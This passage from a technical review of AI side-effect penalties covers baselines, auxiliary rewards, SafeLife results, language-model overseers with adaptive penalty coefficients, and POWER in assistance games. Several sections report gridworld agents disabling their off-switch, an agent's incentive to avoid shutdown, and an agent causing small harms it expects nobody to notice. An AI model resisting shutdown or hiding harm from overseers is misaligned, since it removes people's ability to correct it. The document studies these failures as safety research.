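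Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 0 over the first 9,000 and stayed there. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored behaviour with a performance function that the agent never saw, scaled so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the unsafe behaviour 0. For every penalty in every environment, they tried eight values of the penalty coefficient between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes.

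They also tested an environment in which the agent can disable an off-switch to reach its goal. Their method for averaging over rollouts didn't work there, so they have no results for the stepwise baseline.

| Environment | Deviation measure | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
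| Vase on belt | Undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase on belt | Attainable utility, decreases only | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Vase on belt | All others | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Box | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off-switch | Relative reachability and attainable utility, decreases only | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
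| Off-switch | Unreachability; relative reachability and attainable utility, absolute change | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

Some of the passes are weak evidence that the penalty works. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the belt with the vase, since the task reward gave it no reason to interfere or offset. Unreachability passes the sushi test because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is then always at its maximum of 1, and saving the dish can't lower it. The starting-state baseline does well on the belt with the vase because the vase happens to be whole at the start.

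The box environment, where the agent scored 0 without a penalty, gives clearer evidence that a penalty can prevent damage. Replacing unreachability with relative reachability or attainable utility raised the score there from 0 to nearly 1 under every baseline.

The search over penalty coefficients makes the results look better than a designer could expect in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose the coefficient by looking at the hidden performance function, which expresses what the designer wants. The study therefore shows that at least one of the eight values works for a given combination, but not that a designer could find that value without knowing the true preferences.

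### Turner and colleagues' ablation study

Turner and colleagues kept one set of parameters for all the variants of AUP and changed one part of the method at a time, which is known as an ablation study. They used five gridworlds:

| Environment | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
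| Correction | Disabling the off-switch |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. In Correction, the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished.

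By default, each trial used 30 auxiliary rewards, which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The discount rate was 0.996 and $\lambda$ was 0.67. The agent learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes. It explored randomly for the first 4,000, then mostly chose the action that looked best under the AUP reward. This model-free version of AUP compares single steps. Its performance curves are averages over 50 trials. The other versions of AUP used the same learned Q-values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, which allowed them to use rollouts.

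| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with stepwise baseline, rollouts and absolute change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP, without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
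| AUP counting decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The failures match the arguments about the baselines. The agent with the starting-state baseline stops the pallet, the one with the never-acted baseline puts the vase back, and the one that counts only decreases disables the off-switch. Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts were long enough to include the relevant events.

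The last row doesn't show that random rewards are better than state-indicator rewards. The relative reachability agent used the never-acted baseline and counted only decreases, which can account for both of its failures. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute change. Krakovna and colleagues' results support part of this, because relative reachability with the stepwise baseline didn't put the vase back.

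The two studies report different off-switch behavior under the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents left the switch alone, and they think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Tuning may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues picked the best coefficient for each environment, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 throughout the ablation.

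Turner and colleagues also varied the parameters of the model-free agent. With a low discount rate, ordinary movement was penalized more heavily, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. In Options, the agent performed best at a rate of about 0.996 and worse as the rate approached 1, because the Q-values took more experience to learn. With a small $\lambda$, the agent caused the side effect again.

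Turner and colleagues' most surprising finding is that five random auxiliary rewards were enough, even though none of them described a crate or a person as something to protect. They take this as evidence that the attainable values of different rewards tend to change together. However, the environments were tiny, so five random rewards could cover a much larger share of what the agent might do there than they could in a real room.

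Both studies report early results from small gridworlds with tabular agents. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues repeats some of the tests with a closely related method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to reach possible future goals. In deterministic environments, the version of this method with a baseline gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. With exact values, over 10 random seeds, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with the never-acted baseline. It avoided the side effect in the box environment both with and without the baseline.

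They then replaced the exact values with estimates from a small neural network and used 50 seeds. Interference fell from 0.64 per episode without the baseline to 0.05 with it. The agent still caused 0.22 side effects per episode in the box environment. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, it caused an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for an agent without any such reward. The drop in interference supports the earlier finding, but this is not an independent replication because Krakovna led both studies and the environments overlap.

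### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline performed well in both studies, but the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends the never-acted baseline instead. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. The total penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase. Under the never-acted baseline, the default outcome is an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

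*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, gives a second example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps moving unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the result of doing nothing, so it adds no further penalty, while braking would probably be penalized as an unnecessary change.

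Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but the open door was only a means of getting to the store, while the unbroken vase was the purpose of the rescue. An impact measure computed without the task reward cannot distinguish the two.

Vika therefore proposes using the never-acted baseline and using the task reward to protect the results of the task. On the conveyor belt, the designer could give a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its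 task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

If the task reward comes only at a few moments, the designer could restart the never-acted baseline each time the agent collects reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline would start with the vase off the belt, so keeping it there would incur no penalty. Vika notes that this version still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end. The never-acted baseline also depends on how many steps have passed, so the current state doesn't determine the penalty unless it includes a clock.

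Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo any of its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. It could close the door, but it could not put the vase back on the belt. This requires a reliable graph and a task with a definite goal.

Naiff and Goel allow some offsetting over short periods. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again, and they think even undesirable offsetting may do little harm if it happens soon. Undoing a change long afterwards is riskier, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change. This rule is reasonable for doors, but it wouldn't protect the vase on the belt, because the agent can put the vase back a moment after rescuing it.

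### When doing nothing causes a crash

Every comparison with a no-op relies on the assumption that doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too.

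Penalizing gains as well as losses makes this problem worse. Suppose the agent's total attainable value is 10 if it drives safely, 9 if it drives safely but spills the coffee, and 0 if it crashes. With the crash as the baseline, the absolute penalty is 10 for driving safely, 9 for also spilling the coffee, and 0 for crashing, so spilling the coffee lowers the agent's penalty.

The vase world has the same problem if the floor slopes and the robot rolls through the vase unless it brakes or steers. The states, moves and transition probabilities can stay the same, and only the label "no-op" moves from staying put to going through the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is now 0. The penalty for braking is 5.22, the same as for breaking the vase before, and the penalty for steering towards Detour is 5.69. With the task reward at the right door, the robot breaks the vase for every value of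 $\lambda$.

The never-acted baseline can have this problem too. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over a car from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case the car would also crash if the agent never acted.

One reply is that a baseline doesn't have to be safe. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes it as what happens by default, used only to filter out events the agent didn't cause. This works for the sushi, since the person would have eaten it if the agent had never existed. It is less convincing for a driver, because an agent responsible for the steering has caused any crash that results from letting go of the wheel.

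Another reply is to choose a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, but note that this policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a policy they know to be safe, which takes time and isn't always possible. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

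In the discussion under Vika's post, TurnTrout suggests training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens, and comparing the agent with it at each step. For a car, this policy could be a basic program that keeps the car in its lane and brakes for obstacles. Spilling the coffee would then count as a side effect, as long as the basic program drives smoothly enough not to spill it. But this comparison wouldn't penalize the agent for any damage that the basic program would also have done, so the designer would have to check the program's side effects first.

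## Which candidate rewards to count

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to decide which candidate rewards to include in the penalty. Ideally the penalty would use the true reward, but nobody can write it down. The early work on AUP uses a few arbitrary rewards instead, in the hope that an agent that stays able to earn those will also stay able to earn the true one.

### Do attainable values rise and fall together?

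The hope rests on the following argument:

1. An action that changes attainable value for one reward tends to change it in the same direction for other rewards.
2. The true reward is one of these other rewards.
3. Therefore, an agent that keeps attainable value steady for a few arbitrary rewards will usually keep it steady for the true reward.

Attainable values can't move together for all rewards, since every real choice means giving up an alternative, but they might for most of the rewards a designer would draw. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the environment and on how the designer picks the rewards. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable values are strongly correlated across reward functions. They think this may explain their results in SafeLife, described below, and earlier success in training one network to predict the value functions of many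 goals.

The premise about the true reward is partly a matter of definition, because it requires the true reward to be a function of the states. This is impossible if the states leave out something people care about. The premise also requires the true reward to behave like the rewards in the auxiliary set, which is an empirical claim about what people want. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, since the true reward could be an exception to a strong average correlation. How probable it is depends on a prior over true rewards.

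In the vase world, attainable values are positively correlated among rewards for whole-vase states and among rewards for broken-vase states. Across the five starting states, the values for the Left and Detour rewards have a correlation of 0.99, while the values for the Left and Right-broken rewards have a correlation of −0.64.

Suppose the designer uses AUP's absolute change with only one state-indicator reward, chosen at random. If that reward is given in a whole-vase state, the penalty is between 7.29 and 9 for breaking the vase and at most 1.71 for the full detour to Right. If it is given in Right-broken, the penalty is 0.9 for breaking the vase and 1.47 for the detour. If it is given in Left-broken, the penalties are 0.81 and 1.32 respectively. So in two of the five cases, breaking the vase has the lower penalty, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot take the detour. Drawing several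 rewards makes this less likely, which fits the finding in the first AUP gridworlds that five random rewards were enough.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

SafeLife tests the argument in random levels with billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of live neighbours determines whether it comes to life, dies or stays the same. SafeLife adds an agent that sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. The agent can move, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. The rules of the Game of Life do not change the eight cells around the agent, so it can disrupt a changing pattern by walking up to it.

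Green cells take the place of the vase. The task reward doesn't depend on them, but Turner and colleagues stipulate that the true reward does. At the end of an episode, they compare the green cells with the arrangement that would have resulted if the level had run without the agent. The side-effect score is the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. The score therefore compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, while the penalty compares each action with a no-op.

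In the first gridworlds, each auxiliary reward gave every state a random number. With billions of states, an agent would need far too much experience to learn attainable values for such a reward. The SafeLife agent instead acts at random for its first 100,000 steps, and its observations are used to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compresses each observation to a single number, which is the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learns the attainable values for this reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

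The main baseline is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. For each task, the researchers generally used four sets of eight levels and averaged over five random seeds per set. They tuned the settings only on the easiest of the three tasks that involve creating grey cells, and tested the agents on their training levels.

| Task | What earns reward | Side effects of AUP compared with PPO | Reward of AUP compared with PPO |
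|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Keeping grey cells alive in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | As in append-still-easy, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Keeping grey cells alive while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers gave every agent an extra million steps on append-still, and the figure in the table is from the end of that longer run. AUP avoided some damage there but took much longer, averaging about 780 steps per episode compared with 472 for PPO. On append-spawn, AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's.

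A simpler penalty, which subtracts roughly the number of cells that differ from their initial state, did better than AUP on some of the side-effect scores. The agent with this penalty left more green cells undisturbed than the AUP agent on prune-still-easy and append-still, and both did well on append-still-easy. The green cells in these three tasks don't move on their own, so counting changed cells comes close to measuring the side-effect score directly. The agent with the simpler penalty earned less reward than the AUP agent on all three, partly because the penalty counts a moved crate like any other change, even if the agent can push it back. On append-spawn, where the level changes by itself, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

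The SafeLife results are good evidence that one auxiliary reward, learned without any information about which cells matter, can reduce side effects in a large environment. They are weaker evidence that changes in attainable values are correlated, because the study doesn't measure the correlation and other explanations are possible. AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty began, and Turner and colleagues wonder whether the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an additional signal that guides an agent towards its task and usually requires knowledge of that task.

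The autoencoder's reward also reflects how observations in these levels vary, so it isn't an arbitrary draw. The study includes a more arbitrary alternative, a random weighted sum of the cells in a shrunken image of the level. If attainable values were strongly correlated across nearly all rewards, the random reward should have worked about as well. It reduced side effects only slightly on three of the tasks. On append-spawn, it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48% relative to PPO, although the same paragraph of the paper says it did extremely poorly there.

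### Why more auxiliary rewards didn't help

In the first gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. In SafeLife, the agent did well with one auxiliary reward and poorly with four or eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who leave it as an open question but suggest that a better understanding of what the value networks had learned might help explain it.

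The experiment's design partly explains this result. When the researchers varied the number of auxiliary rewards, they left the autoencoder at its default setting, which compresses each observation to one number. As the paper describes it, every auxiliary reward is then either that number or a positive multiple of it. Eight such rewards rank all policies in the same way, so the experiment tested eight networks trained on essentially the same reward and could hardly have shown a benefit from including a wider range of goals. This doesn't explain why the additional networks did harm.

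The researchers also tried autoencoders that produced codes of 4, 16 or 64 numbers. For most sizes of the training set, longer codes led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder for the agent to learn. When every episode took place in a new level, however, 16-number codes showed signs of substantially reducing side effects without reducing task reward.

A reward that covers more of what could matter is therefore not necessarily better in practice. The agent has to learn the reward's attainable value, and a badly learned value may add noise to the penalty. This experiment doesn't show that several distinct rewards would be useless, but a designer who wants to use them would need to check that the agent learns the attainable value of each one well.

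### Equal weight for every state

Relative reachability counts every state and gives each the same weight, but the designer still has to choose what counts as a separate state. Suppose the robot in the vase world can nudge the broken pieces into different arrangements, and the designer gives each arrangement its own state. There are now $N$ states with a broken vase, namely Right-broken and $N-1$ others, each one step from Right-broken. The original vase world has $N = 2$.

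Breaking the vase still lowers the Q-values for the three whole-vase rewards by 24.39 in total, and it lowers none of the others. If only decreases count, its score is

$$\frac{24.39}{3+N}$$

Stepping from Left to Detour takes the robot one step further from every broken state. That lowers the Q-value by 0.9 for Left, by 0.81 for Right-broken and by 0.729 for each of the others, which gives

$$\frac{1.71 + 0.729(N-1)}{3+N}$$

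| Broken states ($N$) | Breaking the vase | First step of the detour | Whole detour to Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.88 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| 17 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 33 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.31 |

From $N = 33$, the first step of the detour scores as more harmful than breaking the vase. The robot's behaviour changes earlier, from $N = 17$, because the whole detour then has a larger penalty than breaking the vase. The detour also earns less task reward, so the robot won't take it at any value of $\lambda$. Counting gains as well as losses only delays the reversal to $N = 39$.

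The designer could just as easily have raised the score. If the states recorded 20 ways of arranging flowers in the vase, each one step from Left, the score for breaking the vase in the original world would rise from 4.88 to 7.46. The robot, the vase and the damage are the same in all these models, which differ only in whether the designer recorded the flowers or the rubbish in detail.

Drawing rewards at random doesn't avoid the problem. If every state gets a random reward from the same range, the highest-reward state has a broken vase in 40% of draws in the original world and in about 92% when $N = 33$. The robot can still reach such a state after breaking the vase, so breaking it would lose little under most of these rewards. The auxiliary set would then contain many rewards that change together, but mostly in the wrong direction for someone who wants the vase whole.

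The designer can restore the original score by using the value-difference measure's weights $w_x$ to give the broken states a combined weight equal to that of two ordinary states. But this means judging that the arrangement of the rubbish doesn't matter, and it could matter to someone who makes mosaics. A designer who uses equal weights makes a similar judgement indirectly, by deciding how finely to describe each part of the room.

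### Can a useful measure be free of human values?

A measure can easily be neutral if it doesn't have to be useful. For example, a huge penalty on every action except the no-op requires no knowledge of what people want, but it keeps the robot standing still. The dispute is over whether a neutral measure can permit useful work and prevent serious harm.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner proposed AUP, requires an impact measure to be "value-agnostic", meaning that an agent could apply it without complicated information about human goals, and claims that AUP meets this requirement. Krakovna says in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way, a point she credits to Rohin Shah.

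Filan uses the weather to illustrate the difficulty. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city should. The weather ends up very different in both cases, but they seem to differ in how much people care about the result. Krakovna adds an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Losing the water matters only if it was special in some way, and the robot can't tell whether it was without knowing something about people's preferences.

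Turner's argument depends on distinguishing effects that matter to nearly every goal from those that matter only to some. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do almost everything else it could have done, while turning the planet into paperclips uses up energy that almost any other goal would need. According to the post, the content of the auxiliary rewards hardly matters for an advanced agent because power is useful for any goal. A large change in power would therefore show up in a random set of rewards, whatever people value.

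If power is all that matters, one suitable reward should be enough. The post suggests either the agent's own task reward or a reward for being switched on. Neither protects the vase in the vase world. Suppose the task reward is 1 per step at the right door. With this as the only auxiliary reward, breaking the vase earns the robot $9 - 0.9\lambda$ and the detour earns $8.1 - 0.81\lambda$. The second figure is always 90% of the first, so the robot breaks the vase when $\lambda$ is below 10 and stands still when it is above 10. The reward for being switched on is worth 10 in every state, so it produces no penalty.

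This shows how much the distinction leaves out, though it doesn't refute Turner's argument, since breaking a vase doesn't affect the robot's ability to stay on or reach the door. The post says that near-term agents will need auxiliary rewards related to the parts of the environment they should be careful with. It conjectures that a factory robot would move around fairly carefully if its auxiliary rewards were loosely related to cleaning, stacking pallets and so on. The designer wouldn't have to list bad effects or label them as bad, but choosing pallets and cleanliness as the relevant topics requires some idea of what matters in a factory.

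*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on the choice of auxiliary rewards. It describes an agent with several utility functions in strict order of priority, so a lower one matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open. Obeying commands and keeping the off-switch within reach have their own utilities. An AUP-type penalty comes fourth, just above the task. Its auxiliary utilities can include one for whether the off-switch still works, but the proofs require only a sufficiently diverse set. The designer has stated the most important human preferences separately, so the penalty isn't needed to infer them.

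Turner also replies that human values can influence the agent through its off-switch. AUP penalises an agent for changing how likely it is to be switched off, since this changes what it can achieve. If people commit themselves to switching the agent off only when they see bad behaviour, the agent has a reason to avoid anything they would disapprove of. Turner calls this an approval incentive and expects it to give the agent a limited awareness of human values. The incentive depends on people being able to notice the damage, and Turner admits that the agent might still cause small harms if it were practically certain that nobody would find out.

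An experiment from 2025 shows what can go wrong when the auxiliary rewards contain no information about values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses gridworlds based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and can smash any vat next to it. Its auxiliary rewards assign each state a random number between 0 and 1.

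In the simplest level, the agent left 3.8% of the vats whole without the penalty and 99.5% with it. In a matching level with a person trapped in the vat, the agent without the penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat stood on the shortest path. With the penalty, it rescued the person 0.3% of the time, because the random rewards protected the vat equally well whether or not anyone was inside. The researchers had to add a separate term for the trapped person's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

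The penalty also protected the vats less reliably in a more complicated level with no person in it, raising the share left whole only from about 50% to 67%. The paper's example route shows the agent going around the vats, but this may not be typical, since each figure is an average over the last 100 training episodes.

Lindner and colleagues divide a full reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat the rest of the environment. An impact penalty is then a rough substitute for the environmental part, and it works as long as most large changes are for the worse. With AUP, a designer can also choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects are worse. But those rewards then have to approximate the environmental part over all states, and the designer can misspecify them like any other reward.

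Why, then, should a designer who has to specify or learn human preferences anyway use an impact measure? Krakovna accepts that using one may not be easier than learning values in general. She suggests that preferences could enter through the description of the states or the weights on the options that the measure tracks. She sees interpretability as a possible advantage, since people may find one identifiable part of the reward responsible for low impact easier to understand than a single learned reward that covers everything. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high, which demands less of the auxiliary rewards. A badly chosen reward would then often lead to an unnecessary question instead of preventing a rescue, though the agent would still fail to ask about harms that the rewards don't register.

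### Choosing features instead of rewards

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, with its millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, makes the same kind of choice with features. Naiff and Goel give it a simple form for a rewardless MDP. Each feature $\phi_i$ assigns a number to a state, and the impact is the expected largest difference between the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline state $s_t^b$:

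$$D(s_t, s_t^b) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i \bigl|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s_t^b)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

Taking the maximum prevents the dilution that affected the equal-weight average. If one feature is 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, breaking the vase scores at least 1, however many features describe the pieces. But a single badly chosen feature can dominate the measure. If the robot's position is also a feature, with a difference of 1 between neighbouring places, an ordinary step scores 1 as well. The designer has to leave out the position or give it a smaller scale.

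Naiff and Goel borrow an extreme case from earlier work. Suppose an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and the AI can predict that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a designer has to specify which aspects of the world are relevant to people. Looking only at large objects wouldn't help, because that would still include the planets.

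If the long list only has to detect something like a world takeover, the exact choice of variables hardly matters, as long as there are many and they cover different parts of human life. This is plausible, and it resembles Turner's argument about power. But the list won't protect a vase unless somebody includes vases in it.

Coarse features are supposed to keep the agent from reacting to irrelevant detail, but Lindner and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, small disturbances can grow until they affect coarse features too. For example, an agent's ordinary movements can eventually change the weather. Second, an advanced agent might do better with its own representation, and the designer would then no longer control how detailed the features are.

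Another version reviewed by Naiff and Goel penalises the change in distance from one step to the next. With $d_t$ as the distance from the baseline after $t$ steps and $d_0 = 0$, all the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\bigr) = \gamma^T d_T$$

Only the final distance remains in the total. A robot that paces between two places and ends where it started therefore receives no penalty, whereas AUP would penalize it for every step. The drawback is that temporary harm, such as an injury that heals before the end of the episode, also receives no penalty, even if the features describe it perfectly.

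### Language models as overseers

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has looked at side effects mainly when evaluating agents rather than when training them. One of its examples is ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. The paper trains small agents on examples of actions they must not produce. None of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification in a set of tasks with ambiguous contacts, which the training had not covered. Training on forbidden actions has some of the same difficulty as listing bad effects in advance, because an agent has to generalise from the examples it was given.

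Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary Q-functions with scores from other models. They start from a controlled Markov process, so their method needs neither a true reward nor a discount rate. A main agent gives each available action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$, and $n$ overseers give it scores $q_i(s,a)$. The method picks the action with the highest value of

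$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action.

The coefficient adjusts itself as the agent acts. After each action, somebody or something reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the next coefficient is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. A harmful action raises $\lambda$, and a run of safe ones lowers it. Suppose the baseline action never causes a loss and every other action gets a positive penalty. Some threshold $\bar\lambda$ then exists above which the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati prove that if $\lambda_0$ starts no more than $\eta$ above this threshold, the average loss over the first $m$ actions is at most

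$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{m}$$

The guarantee can be loose at first. With $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it allows the average to exceed the target by 0.11 after 100 actions.

One of their tests uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with human annotations for 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates the usefulness of about five available actions at each step, and separate calls to the same model count the violations that each action would involve. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 act as overseers, each with its own concern: preventing harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games have no do-nothing action, so the baseline is the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counts only violations in excess of that minimum. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

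| Method | Violation rate | Highest $\lambda$ reached | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With the 15% target, violations fell by about 40% and the reward stayed about the same. The stricter targets reduced the reward more, although the runs varied considerably. Overman and Bayati also report that the method kept violations close to the target in a test on software engineering tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent. In that test, it worked with one to ten overseers, and adding overseers made the control more precise.

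Meeting the target is only weak evidence that the overseers were well chosen. The rule raises $\lambda$ after every excess violation and can fall back on the baseline action, which has none. The agent could therefore meet the target in the long run even with poor overseers, as long as they scored every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. The quality of the overseers affects how much useful work the agent can still do. Let $B$ be the largest advantage in utility that any action has over the baseline, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A coefficient of $B/\kappa$ is enough to rule out all harmful actions. If $B$ is 6, a coefficient of 2 is enough when the overseers penalise every harmful action by at least 3, but a coefficient of 60 could be needed when the smallest penalty is 0.1. At 60, the agent would also give up many harmless actions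 that the overseers happened to score differently from the baseline.

These scores lack much of what made AUP's auxiliary rewards attractive. An overseer for honesty scores only the current action, not what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer also chooses the moral concerns explicitly, so the method doesn't depend on arbitrary goals being correlated with the true one. Choosing them explicitly is reasonable where people can name the relevant concerns and a model can detect violations. But if every overseer gave a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the penalty would be zero and no value of $\lambda$ would prevent the action.

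## Whether preserving many values protects an unknown true reward

The hope that a few arbitrary rewards can stand in for the true one has so far rested on results from small environments and SafeLife, and on a guess that attainable values rise and fall together. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli look for theoretical support. They describe a situation in which an agent doesn't yet know the true reward, and prove that its best policy depends on how well it can still pursue a range of possible rewards.

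### The delayed specification game

An assistance game has two players, a human and an artificial assistant, who share a reward function that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli study a simple case they call a delayed specification assistance game.

The true reward function is drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ at the start. The assistant knows $\mathcal{D}$ but not which reward was drawn. Both players see the state of the environment. The human does nothing until a random time $t$, then announces the whole reward function. The assistant has no other way to learn about the reward. The time $t$ doesn't depend on anything the assistant has done, and the human's actions don't change the environment.

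After the announcement, the assistant faces an ordinary MDP and should follow an optimal policy for the reward it has just learned. The open question is how it should act until then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli compare the assistant to an Uber driver who has no customer yet. The driver doesn't know the next destination, but can wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

To say how good a waiting place is, they use POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues introduced as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals:

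$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr]$$

The expectation averages over the rewards that $\mathcal{D}$ allows. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

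If the five state-indicator rewards in the vase world are equally likely and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average attainable value from Left is $44.2/5 = 8.84$ and the average current reward is 0.2. The POWER of Left is therefore $(8.84 - 0.2)/9 = 0.96$.

| State | Average attainable value | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.84 | 0.96 |
| Detour | 8.68 | 0.94 |
| Right | 8.19 | 0.89 |
| Right-broken | 3.80 | 0.40 |
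| Left-broken | 3.80 | 0.40 |

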